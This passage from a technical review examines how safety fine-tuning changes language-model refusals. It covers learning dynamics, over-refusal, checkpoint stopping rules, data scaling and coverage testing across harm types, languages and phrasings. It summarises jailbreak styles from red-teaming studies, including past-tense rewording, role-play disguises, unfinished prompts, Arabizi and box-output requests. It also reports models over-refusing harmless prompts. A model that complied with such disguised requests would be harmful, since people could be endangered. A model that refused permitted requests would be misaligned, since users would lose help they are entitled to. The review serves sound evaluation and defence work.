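
A refusal can become more likely well before it shows up in B. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. At intervals, they added up the probabilities each model gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases. For the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the total for Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. At that level, a model will normally still answer if the software always picks the most likely token, so B will not change. If the software samples tokens instead, some replies will open with a refusal. The list includes phrases such as "No," that can also open a helpful answer, so the total overstates refusal on some prompts, though barely on the hurricane request.

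Their explanation draws on learning dynamics, the study of how a training step on one example changes a model's output on another. A simplified version treats the model as choosing between refusing and answering. Let p(x) be the probability that it refuses prompt x, and z(x) the log-odds, log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))]. One small training step on a harmful prompt x, with refusal as the target, changes the log-odds on some other prompt x′ by about

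Δz(x′) ≈ η × (1 − p(x)) × K(x′, x)

where η is the learning rate. K(x′, x) measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights. To get it, one lists how much z(x) would respond to a small change in each weight, makes the same list for z(x′), multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The full version used by Lu, Xu and colleagues has matrices in place of these single numbers, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and they apply it only to the first token of the answer.

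Suppose the model starts with a 2% chance of refusing each of three requests, and a developer trains it only on the request about the neighbour's email account until it refuses that request 95% of the time. The log-odds of refusing it rise by 6.8. If K between the Linux question and the email request is 60% of the email request's K with itself, the log-odds for the Linux question rise by 4.1, and the model refuses it 55% of the time. If the corresponding figure for the hurricane question is 10%, the model refuses it only 4% of the time. This example is invented and relies on K staying constant. Lu, Xu and colleagues found that K was roughly stable during training, and high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful.

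The formula also suggests why B might rise and then fall in a mixed run. A training step on a harmless prompt lowers the log-odds of refusal in proportion to p(x′), the current chance of refusing that prompt. At the start that chance is 2%, so harmless examples have almost no effect on refusals, while the factor for harmful examples is 98%. The balance shifts once the model refuses most harmful prompts and too many harmless ones. In the 70/30 runs above, B was falling by the last checkpoint in four of the five models and nearly flat in the fifth. This fits the explanation, but three checkpoints per run are weak evidence, and Zbib and colleagues did not test the explanation.

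Lu, Xu and colleagues measure only the overall size of the matrix K, which shows how strongly a step on one prompt affects another but not whether it pushes towards refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the weight changes for harmful training examples were more similar to those for refusing a harmless but risky-looking prompt than to those for answering it. Training on harmful data can therefore make the model more likely to refuse such prompts, even when the dataset pairs them with helpful answers. The changes for different harmful examples were also similar to one another, so they add up, while those for harmless examples varied more. This may be why 1,000 refusals among 21,000 examples can have so much influence. Chen and colleagues found little similarity between clearly harmless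 prompts and harmful ones, so the rise on the hurricane question is harder to explain this way.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on behaviour in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions three times, moving further from the original each time. Before the fine-tune, a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the closest versions. After fine-tuning on refusals mixed with ordinary harmless data, it refused 71.4% of the closest versions and 45.4% of the most distant ones. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused 100% and 96.4%. The account predicts this decline with distance, but the distant versions are also vaguer, so distance may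 not be the only cause.

An intervention provides the best evidence that similarity causes the problem. Before the fine-tune, Lu, Xu and colleagues trained the models to represent harmful prompts and risky-looking harmless ones differently, which lowered K between the two groups. The same fine-tune then did less damage. On OR-Bench, a test of risky-looking harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% instead of 34%, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts hardly changed (94% against 95%). Adding the same risky-looking prompts to the ordinary fine-tune raised the share answered on OR-Bench only to 53%.

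The harmless test set therefore has to include prompts that resemble the harmful training data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training only on disguised harmful requests raised the refusal rate for similarly worded harmless requests from 14–22% to 74–94%. The rate for plain harmless prompts rose only to 32–55%, so measuring B on plain prompts alone would have missed much of the damage.

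### A stopping rule with two rates

Zbib and colleagues set a minimum for H and choose the candidate with the lowest B among those that meet it. To tune the strength of their edit, Kasliwal and colleagues instead cap B at 10%, or 15% for health and legal requests, and choose the setting with the highest H within that cap.

Either rule needs a fallback for when no checkpoint qualifies. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes one. A checkpoint qualifies if the robot completes at most 10% of the tasks it should stop doing and its success rate on the other tasks has dropped by no more than 10 points. The researchers choose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success rate on the other tasks, or the earlier one if there is a tie. If none qualifies, they drop the second limit and rank the checkpoints that meet the first.

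For refusals, the limits would be an H of at least 90% and a rise in B of at most 10 points. In the 70/30 runs, the rule picks step 200 for ALLaM and step 150 for Fanar. No checkpoint of the other three models qualifies, so the fallback picks step 50 for each, where B is between 24.6% and 35.1%. A developer who got that result would probably do better to change the data than to ship the checkpoint.

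The rule works only if the developer keeps training for a while and then chooses a checkpoint. A developer who stopped at the first checkpoint with an H above 90% would have stopped training ALLaM at step 50.

No property of the curves says that the limit should be 90%. Suppose a share s of real requests is harmful, a missed refusal costs m and a needless refusal costs n. The average cost per request is then

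cost = s × (1 − H) × m + (1 − s) × B × n

For ALLaM, step 50 is better than step 200 only if m is more than 3.5 × (1 − s)/s times n. If 1% of requests are harmful, a missed refusal has to be about 350 times as bad as a needless one, and if 10% are, it has to be about 32 times as bad. The developers of a homework helper and of a service that screens orders for dangerous chemicals could therefore reasonably choose different checkpoints from the same run. The value of m is an average, because some replies that aren't refusals are harmless.

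Rules that look neutral involve the same choice. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard model that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, must ask a person first or should refuse. The researchers set the threshold between acting and asking by minimising the sum of the error rates for asking too often and asking too seldom. The equivalent for refusals is to minimise B + (1 − H). If 1% of requests are harmful, this treats a missed refusal as 99 times as bad as a needless one.

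Zbib and colleagues chose the threshold on separate development data and froze it before testing. They advise developers to set the target and the costs before picking a configuration, but they selected their own mixtures on the same prompts they used to report the results, so those scores probably overstate performance slightly. The size of the selection set also matters. With 200 harmful prompts, the 95% interval around an H of 90% is about four points either way, so a checkpoint can meet the target by chance.

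## How results change with the amount and difficulty of safety data

If no checkpoint is good enough, the developer has to decide whether to collect more data or different data. Developers usually use a data-scaling curve to guide this decision. To make one, they train several copies of the same starting model on different amounts of safety data, test each copy on the same prompts and plot the results against the amount of data. Each point on the curve needs a separate training run, unlike checkpoints, which can all come from one run.

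For Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, researchers kept the helpfulness data fixed and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000 examples. The worst answers became safer and average helpfulness held steady, but the model refused harmless borderline prompts more often. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues added much smaller amounts of safety data to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred safety examples made the models much safer, but larger amounts made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

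Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used Bianchi's safety examples to produce a more detailed curve in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus randomly selected safety examples, then tested it on disguised harmful requests. ASR was about 58% with no safety examples, 38.7% with 100, 27.4% with 150, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. Each extra example lowered ASR by an average of 0.23 percentage points between 100 and 150 examples. Between 500 and 1,000, the average reduction was 0.003 points per example, while over-refusal kept rising.

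The choice of examples mattered most on the steep part of the curve. When Pham and colleagues used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over harm categories, ASR at 150 examples was 20.4% instead of 27.4%. At 1,000 examples, the same method lowered ASR by less than a percentage point.

### More data or more steps?

The number of optimiser steps in a run is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

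so a developer who keeps the epochs and batch size fixed gives a larger dataset more steps. If the larger dataset then does better, either the new examples or the extra steps could be responsible. This hardly affects the curve above, because the 20,000 ordinary instructions dominate every run. Adding 1,000 safety examples raises the number of steps only from about 469 to 492. When the dataset contains nothing but safety examples, though, ten times the data means ten times the steps.

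In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) acknowledged having this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on between 100 and 63,094 preference pairs, always for two epochs. One series of runs used the original pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and another used a filtered subset in which every pair had one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer. The test prompts discouraged the model from refusing, and its ASR on them before training was 34.9%. The step counts below are calculated from their batch size of 256.

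| Pairs | Steps (approx.) | ASR, original pairs | ASR, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 39–42 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 156 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 313 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 493 | 9.9% | – |

The optimiser took only one or two steps on the 100 pairs in the first row, so that result doesn't show that 100 pairs are too few to teach a model anything. Training on 5,000 of the original pairs for eight epochs would help separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more pairs, because it takes as many steps as training on 20,000 pairs for two epochs. If ASR fell to about 16%, the extra steps would account for the difference, and if it stayed near 25%, the extra pairs would. Guan and colleagues didn't do this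 run. Its weakness is that eight passes over the same pairs give the model more opportunity to overfit them.

The last two columns can be compared without this problem, because both series took about the same number of steps at each size. Filtering clearly helped, and training on the 5,406 filtered pairs even gave better results than training on all 63,094 original pairs, with less than a tenth of the steps. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives a likely reason. In a check of 43,452 pairs from the same dataset, a judge model rated 82% of the preferred answers unsafe. A preferred answer can be unsafe because the label only marks the safer of two answers, and both can be harmful.

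The 1.5B model reached an ASR of 0.3%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look alarming rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures with the same 5,406 pairs. Its ASR on the same attack fell from 29.7% to zero, and its refusal rate on the harmless prompts fell from 10.8% to 8.8%.

### Testing on topics and styles left out of training

A scaling curve can also look too good because the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, designed the Egida dataset to prevent this. It contains 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics, in plain form and in 20 attack styles, for 61,830 prompts in total. No topic or attack style appears in both the training and test sets. The training topics included cybercrime, violence and hate speech, while the test topics were weapons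 and drugs, non-violent crime, and health.

For each of four models, the researchers paired the model's own unsafe answers to the training prompts with safe answers from other models, which gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model. DPO on all the pairs cut ASR on the unseen topics and styles by 10–30%, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B instead improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

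Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that the most successful unseen attack style still worked about 5% of the time. The attack success rate varied little between topics but considerably between styles, and the most effective styles differed by model. They also varied the number of training topics from one to six and the number of styles from one to twelve. The amount of data had a stronger effect than its variety.

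The "unseen" topics and styles may not have been entirely new to the models. The original developers had already given all four models safety training, which may well have covered weapons, drugs and fraud. One of the test styles also belongs to the same family as two of the training styles. The results therefore show that a model with some safety training can apply new lessons to other topics and styles, which is a weaker finding than showing that a model can learn to refuse from scratch.

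The amount of safety data that led to over-refusal varied widely between models. With up to about 6,500 pairs, the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three models, but in Llama-3.1-70B it rose above 20% at close to 4,000 pairs. The researchers then built sets of 10,000 to 100,000 pairs for two of the models. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts that look alarming and up to 70% of a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rates hardly changed, even with 100,000 pairs.

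Model family seems to explain the difference better than model size, because the 70B Llama model became over-cautious on far less data than the 8B one. The larger datasets also drew on additional sources, so they differ from the smaller ones in content as well as amount. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize", which can also appear in helpful answers.

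They recommend leaving ordinary preference data out of the mixture, because adding it raised ASR in every combination they tried. They based that advice only on ASR, which doesn't measure over-refusal, and the refusal-only runs in the Arabic study show how severe over-refusal can become.

### Difficulty measured on the model's own answers

Counting examples gives them all equal weight, although a model learns little from a request that it already refuses every time. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* describes a way to measure how much a particular model can still learn from each prompt and applies it to two models with existing safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

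1. They took 5,000 harmful requests disguised as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings.
2. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, choosing its tokens partly at random.
3. Three judge models labelled every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed. The share of harmful answers among the 64 is the prompt's harmful rate.
4. The researchers kept only the prompts with a harmful rate strictly between 0 and 1. At 0, there is no observed failure to correct. At 1, the model has written no safe answer that could serve as a training target.
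5. For each remaining prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random. They then used SFT to train the model on the half of the prompts with the highest harmful rates.

| Harmful rate | Prompts, 8B model | Prompts, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never harmful) | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Above 0, below 5% | 741 | 700 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 |
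| 60–80% | 124 | 174 |
| 80% or more, but not all | 115 | 116 |
| 100% (always harmful) | 5 | 8 |

The 8B model never failed on 2,607 prompts, sometimes failed on 2,388 and always failed on 5. An ordinary ASR hides this breakdown, because a model that always fails on a tenth of the prompts and a model that fails a tenth of the time on every prompt both have an ASR of 10%. The first model hasn't learned to answer some prompts safely, so someone else would have to supply those answers. The second can already produce a safe answer to every prompt but does so unreliably. The 8B model is much closer to the second on this set of requests, since it always failed on only 5 prompts.

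If each prompt's harmful rate is taken as the midpoint of its band, the 8B model's average is about 10%, and the 811 prompts with a rate of 20% or more account for nearly four-fifths of the harmful answers. Among the easier half of the usable prompts, 39% produced exactly one harmful answer in 64. A developer who added prompts at random would mostly add ones the model already handles, although a prompt that produced 64 safe answers could still produce a harmful one.

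The researchers then compared the hardest half with a random half of the usable prompts. In the mixed runs, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of disguised but harmless ones, which had helpful answers. The control runs used ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | 8B: ASR | 8B: disguised harmless refused | 8B: plain harmless refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: disguised harmless refused | 3B: plain harmless refused |
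|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

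Without the harmless prompts, training on the hardest half or the random half makes little difference, since both push ASR close to zero and cause severe over-refusal. In the mixed runs, the hardest half gives an ASR 2.8 points lower than the random half for the 8B model and 3.4 points lower for the 3B model, but refusals of disguised harmless prompts are 19.0 and 13.8 points higher, respectively. Hard examples therefore make the model more cautious, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful successful attacks are compared with unnecessary refusals.

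In the control runs, which used only harmless prompts, the 3B model's ASR fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. A developer who compared the safety runs only with the starting model would credit the safety data with too much of the improvement.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for difficult examples in a different setting, where a developer mixes a little safety data into training for another task. The researchers divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered lowered ASR more in all three models tested.

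Zhang and colleagues also showed that extra safety data can make a model less safe. Averaged over seven tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 20.2% after training on task data alone. Adding one random example from the public dataset BeaverTails for every 100 task examples raised it to 59.2%, which they attribute to noisy examples. When the added examples were all refusals of harmful requests, balanced across categories as in Pham's method, ASR was 27.9%. It fell to 13.7% when they chose the refusals that differed most from the model's current behaviour, measured by its internal activity. Most of the reduction from 59.2% therefore came from removing unsuitable examples, and the rest came from selecting refusals by difficulty.

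### Staging the data from easy to hard

Difficulty can also determine when the model sees an example. Kumar and colleagues tested this with DPO on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting from three models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. Each model answered every training prompt, and a program scored how close in meaning its answer was to the safe and unsafe answers in the pair. A pair is easy if the model's answer is much closer to the safe one.

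The method divides the pairs into three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. Training took as many steps as ordinary DPO, except for one model, which took fewer.

On held-out pairs from the same data, staging raised the share in which the model gave the safe answer the higher probability by only 1.1 to 2.7 points. On three outside sets of harmful prompts, however, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average attack success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero. A classifier could tell the outside prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, so the test involved a distribution shift.

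Staging seems to have helped about equally in harm categories that were rare in training and in those that were common. The harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories, a 75% reduction, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones, a 73% reduction. Kumar and colleagues stress that the gain was largest in the rare categories, but that seems to be because those categories had more failures to remove.

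It is less clear that the order itself was responsible. A fixed easy-to-hard order with no other change lowered the harmful response rate only to 19.3%, and stages with random order inside them lowered it to 19.1%. Gradually admitting harder pairs, without stages, lowered it to 13.9%. But that procedure changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. Let d be a pair's position in the difficulty ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let u be the share of training completed. The eligible share of the data is about √u, so the pair becomes eligible at u = d². If the software draws evenly from the eligible pairs, the pair's frequency relative to ordinary shuffling is

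∫ from d² to 1 of (1/√u) du = 2(1 − d)

Over five epochs, the model would see the easiest pair about ten times and a pair nine-tenths of the way up the difficulty ranking only once. Some of the benefit might therefore come from repeating easy pairs. A shuffled run with the same frequencies would show whether this is so, but the comparison didn't include one. The Arabic study's null result on data order doesn't answer the question because those runs arranged examples by type, not difficulty.

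The emphasis on easy pairs seems to conflict with the benefit of hard examples in the other two studies. The models' different starting points may explain this. A model without any refusal behaviour can learn from easy pairs, whereas one that already refuses most harmful requests has nothing to learn from them. When Kumar and colleagues started from the original models with their safety training intact, staging kept safety on the outside prompts the same or improved it slightly, because few failures were left to remove.

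### What a plateau shows

A flat curve for one model does not show how much data another model of the same size needs. The same study repeated the staged training with 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs. On the outside prompts, Llama-3-8B's average harmful response rate was 12.3%, 10.3% and 11.4%, which looks flat, although these are single runs. Qwen3-8B's rates were 46.0%, 16.1% and 4.0%, so adding the last quarter of the data cut its rate by three-quarters.

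Ordinary DPO on all the pairs left Llama-3-8B's harmful response rate at 23.6%, about twice the rate after staged training on half of them. The model had therefore not reached a limit set by the data alone. Changing the model, the data or the training recipe can move a plateau.

A test set can become too easy to measure further improvement. After training on harmful prompts alone, the 3B model in the self-mined study had an ASR of about 1% on one test set and zero on two others. Those scores could barely fall any further, even if the model had more to learn.

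The added data may also repeat what the model has already seen. Egida's largest training set has 6,410 pairs built from fewer than 2,949 underlying requests, so each request appears more than twice on average, in different styles. This may partly explain why most of the gains came from the first 2,000 pairs.

Suppose that 80% of a developer's test prompts are plain questions and 20% hide the request inside a story, while the training data contain only plain questions. The first 1,000 examples reduce ASR on plain questions from 30% to 1% but leave it at 60% on stories, so overall ASR falls from 36.0% to 12.8%. Another 9,000 plain questions reduce ASR on plain questions to 0.5%, but overall ASR only falls to 12.4%. The curve is now almost flat because the model has little left to learn from plain questions. If 300 story examples then reduce ASR on stories to 10%, overall ASR falls to 2.4%.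 If the test set had also contained only plain questions, the curve would have flattened at 0.5% and the training would have looked finished.

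## Which harms, languages and phrasings the training has reached

A developer can find a gap like the one with the stories only by splitting the test results by kind of request, which a coverage grid does systematically. Its rows are harm categories, such as fraud or weapons, and its columns are combinations of language and phrasing, such as plain Swahili or English inside a story. Each cell has its own H, measured on held-out harmful prompts of that kind, and its own B, measured on matching harmless prompts.

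### Learning curves and left-out columns

Testing every cell at every checkpoint produces a learning curve for each cell. Suppose H for plain Swahili fraud requests starts at 25% and reaches 60%, 80% and 88% at three checkpoints. The curve is still climbing, so more steps on the same data may help. If H instead goes from 25% to 48%, 50% and 50% while the English cell reaches 98%, the developer probably needs different data.

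A high H doesn't show whether the model learned from examples in that cell or from examples elsewhere. To find out, the developer can train another copy of the starting model without any examples from one column, then test it on that column. The invented figures below are values of H for fraud requests.

| Training data | English, plain | English, story | Swahili, plain | Swahili, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
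| None (starting model) | 40% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| All columns | 98% | 90% | 92% | 84% |
| No Swahili | 98% | 90% | 50% | 22% |
| No stories | 98% | 62% | 92% | 47% |

The share of the improvement that transfers is

transfer = (H without the column − H at the start) / (H with all columns − H at the start)

The figure is 37% (25/67) for plain Swahili and only 16% for Swahili stories, although the model saw many stories in English. English stories do better, at 60%, when the training data contain no stories in either language.

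The developer can also leave out a row, for example by removing every weapons example in all languages and phrasings, and check whether H on weapons still rises. It should rise if the model uses one internal mechanism for several types of harm. In either case, the developer should replace the removed examples with others so that both runs take the same number of steps. The starting model's earlier safety training may also have covered the missing row or column, as it may have covered Egida's "unseen" topics and styles.

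### How many prompts a cell needs

Two cells can differ by luck alone, so each H needs a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the Wilson interval runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to zero width when p is 0% or 100%, which makes it useless for a model that refuses every test prompt.

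To compare two cells with different prompts, the developer needs an interval for the difference. When neither rate is close to 0% or 100%, its half-width is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If H is 90% in one cell and 84% in another, with 200 prompts in each, the difference is 6 points, give or take 6.6, so the two cells might be equally good. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,000 prompts per cell.

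Showing that failures are rare takes even more prompts. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 prompts without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Egida's 27 topics and 20 attack styles make 540 combinations, and testing each one with 299 prompts would take 161,460 prompts in a single language.

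That total is a low estimate for two reasons. First, a single failure raises the requirement for a cell from 299 prompts to 473, and a cell with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have at least one failure in 299 prompts 78% of the time. Second, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If all 540 cells had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about 27 would pass by chance. Having 95% confidence in all of them at once takes 925 prompts per cell, or 499,500 in total.

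The prompts must also be independent, and 15 rewordings of one request are not. If each request has m variants and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 15 variants and a correlation of 0.5, 299 prompts are worth about 37, and a clean result bounds the failure rate only at about 8%.

### Pooling cells

Few developers could run that many prompts, so they usually compromise by pooling cells. With 15 prompts per cell, the whole grid takes 8,100 prompts, which gives each topic 300 prompts across all styles and each style 405 across all topics. If a topic shows no failures, its average failure rate across styles is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

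However, that average covers 20 styles. If one of them fails 19% of the time and the others never fail, the average is still 0.95%. Testing a style with 15 prompts would probably reveal a failure rate of 19%, but it would miss a rate of 5% almost half the time (46%).

A middle course is to pull each cell's estimate towards its topic's average:

estimate = (failures + w × topic's failure rate) / (prompts + w)

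Here w is the number of prompts the developer treats the topic average as being worth. Suppose a cell has 3 failures in 15 prompts, its topic's failure rate is 2%, and w is 30. The estimate is then 8%, compared with the cell's measured rate of 20%. This is an improvement if the three failures were bad luck, but it hides the problem if the model never learned to refuse that kind of request. It is safer to use pooled results only to decide which cells to retest with fresh prompts, because cells picked for their bad scores tend to score better the second time even if the model hasn't changed.

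### From standard Arabic to Arabizi

The Arabic study is a real example of a missing column, since its harmful training prompts were all in Modern Standard Arabic. Zbib and colleagues tested each model before and after training on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in Arabizi. They also tested the starting models on the same prompts in standard Arabic.

| Model | Standard Arabic at the start, H | Arabizi at the start, B / H | Arabizi after SFT, B / H |
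|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 94.8% | 45.0% / 70.0% | 43.3% / 74.8% |
| Fanar | 93.3% | 3.3% / 43.8% | 2.5% / 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 49.6% / 83.8% | 57.1% / 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.2% | 14.6% / 22.9% | 19.6% / 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 8.3% / 30.0% | 11.2% / 43.3% |

H on Arabizi rose in all five models but stayed below 90% in each. The same training removed 15% to 30% of the non-refusals on Arabizi, compared with 44% to 75% on the main test set, which is mostly standard Arabic. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

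Sampling error makes some of the individual gains uncertain. If we treat the before and after results as independent samples, the Qwen models' gains of 11.9 and 13.3 points are larger than their margins of error, which are about 9 points. Fanar's gain is about as large as its margin, and the gains in ALLaM and Llama are smaller than theirs. Because the prompts were the same both times, comparing the results prompt by prompt would probably be more precise, but Zbib and colleagues report only the totals. Llama's B rose by 7.5 points while its H rose by 4.8, so it may simply have become more reluctant to answer prompts in Arabizi.

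The test has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini converted the prompts into Arabizi, and human reviewers found 8 of 30 sampled conversions unnatural, invalid or changed in meaning. The automatic judge agreed with the human labels on 77.5% of Arabizi replies, compared with 90% for standard Arabic. Zbib and colleagues suspect that the lack of Arabizi in the harmful training data limited the transfer, but they didn't test this by training a model with Arabizi included.

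### Training in dozens of languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) found much better transfer. The study used templates to build harmful and harmless prompts in dozens of languages. A language model replaced the words that made an English request harmful with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with generic words in some versions and local groups, institutions or events in others. Filling the same blanks with harmless words gave matching prompts for measuring over-refusal.

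Existing models were first tested on versions of 200 harmful English prompts in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on the original English prompts, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on its true English rate, but its average ASR on the translated versions was 13.7%. Llama-3.3-70B went the other way, with an ASR of 13.0% on the English originals and 5.3% after translation. The translated prompts also had blanks refilled with different content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Even so, the English results were clearly a poor guide to results in the other languages.

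The versions with local references showed another risk of pooling. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the surrounding words fixed, generic and local words led to unsafe answers about equally often. But of the requests that failed with at least one kind of word, fewer than half failed with both. Two columns with nearly the same average can therefore fail on different requests. In a second set of prompts, testing only one filling of each template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

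They then fine-tuned several models on data from a separate set of requests, expanded into 44 languages. After SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on the multilingual test fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while its refusal rate on the matching harmless prompts rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Olmo-3-7B's attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

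Neuwinger and colleagues report that languages absent from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. Training on many languages may have taught the models to treat requests the same way in any language, whereas the Arabic study's harmful examples were all in one written form. Arabizi may also be harder for models to process. Training separate models on one, five and twenty languages and testing them all on the same unseen languages would help separate these explanations.

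### New phrasings and new kinds of answer

Changing how a request is phrased can matter as much as changing its language. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that several leading chatbots often answered harmful requests they would normally refuse when the requests were reworded to ask how people had done the thing in the past. Fine-tuning on refusals of such questions largely fixed the problem in the model they tried it on. Developers have since replaced those chatbots, but the result is still a good example of a type of phrasing that nobody had thought to test.

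Safety training on one kind of phrasing doesn't always make a model safer on similar kinds. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with harmful requests written as unfinished text. After safety training on three kinds of unfinished prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) rose on most of the other kinds. Refusals improved more on ordinary, complete requests than on unfinished ones. The researchers conclude that the model had learned surface patterns. They also suggest that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency, acquired in its original training, to continue a text smoothly.

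The grid may also need a dimension for the kind of answer the user wants. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked models that accept images the same harmful question in two forms. One asked for a written answer, and the other asked for a box or point marking something in the picture, which a robot or another program could act on. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the question asked for a box or point, depending on the type of harm.

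They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving out one form of refusal data at a time. These are the model's values of H on one set of directly harmful requests.

| Safety data in training | H, written answers | H, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Written form only | 86.5% | 1.8% |
| Box form only | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Both forms | 92.9% | 96.5% |

Training on box-form refusals raised the refusal rate for both boxes and written answers, but training on written refusals lowered the rate for boxes. This may be because the written-refusal mixture still contained ordinary requests for boxes, all answered with boxes, so the model may have learned that such requests always get a box. Training on box-form data alone also raised refusals on a separate set of harmless prompts from 15.3% to 55.0%, compared with 24.7% for the full mixture.

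Shayegani and colleagues also left out a whole row, which covered physical dangers around robots. With the full mixture, H for boxes in that row rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, so a good deal of the training transferred. But the 68.9% is a pooled figure, and H was 97.2% for requests that would endanger people, 59.0% for those that would damage the robot and 64.0% for those that would damage property.

### The drop set

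Gaps in coverage can also arise before training starts. Many developers have the model write its own refusals for the training data, because these are closer to its normal style than refusals from other sources. An automatic filter then discards any reply that isn't a proper refusal. Harmful prompts that never receive a usable refusal, called the drop set, disappear from the training data unless someone deals with them.

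In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,300 requests for political manipulation and gave it one attempt at each. The filter accepted no refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88%), which made up the drop set. The model may most need to learn from these prompts, since it answered them badly even when told to refuse. In the self-mined hardness study, the drop set for the 8B model was only five prompts.

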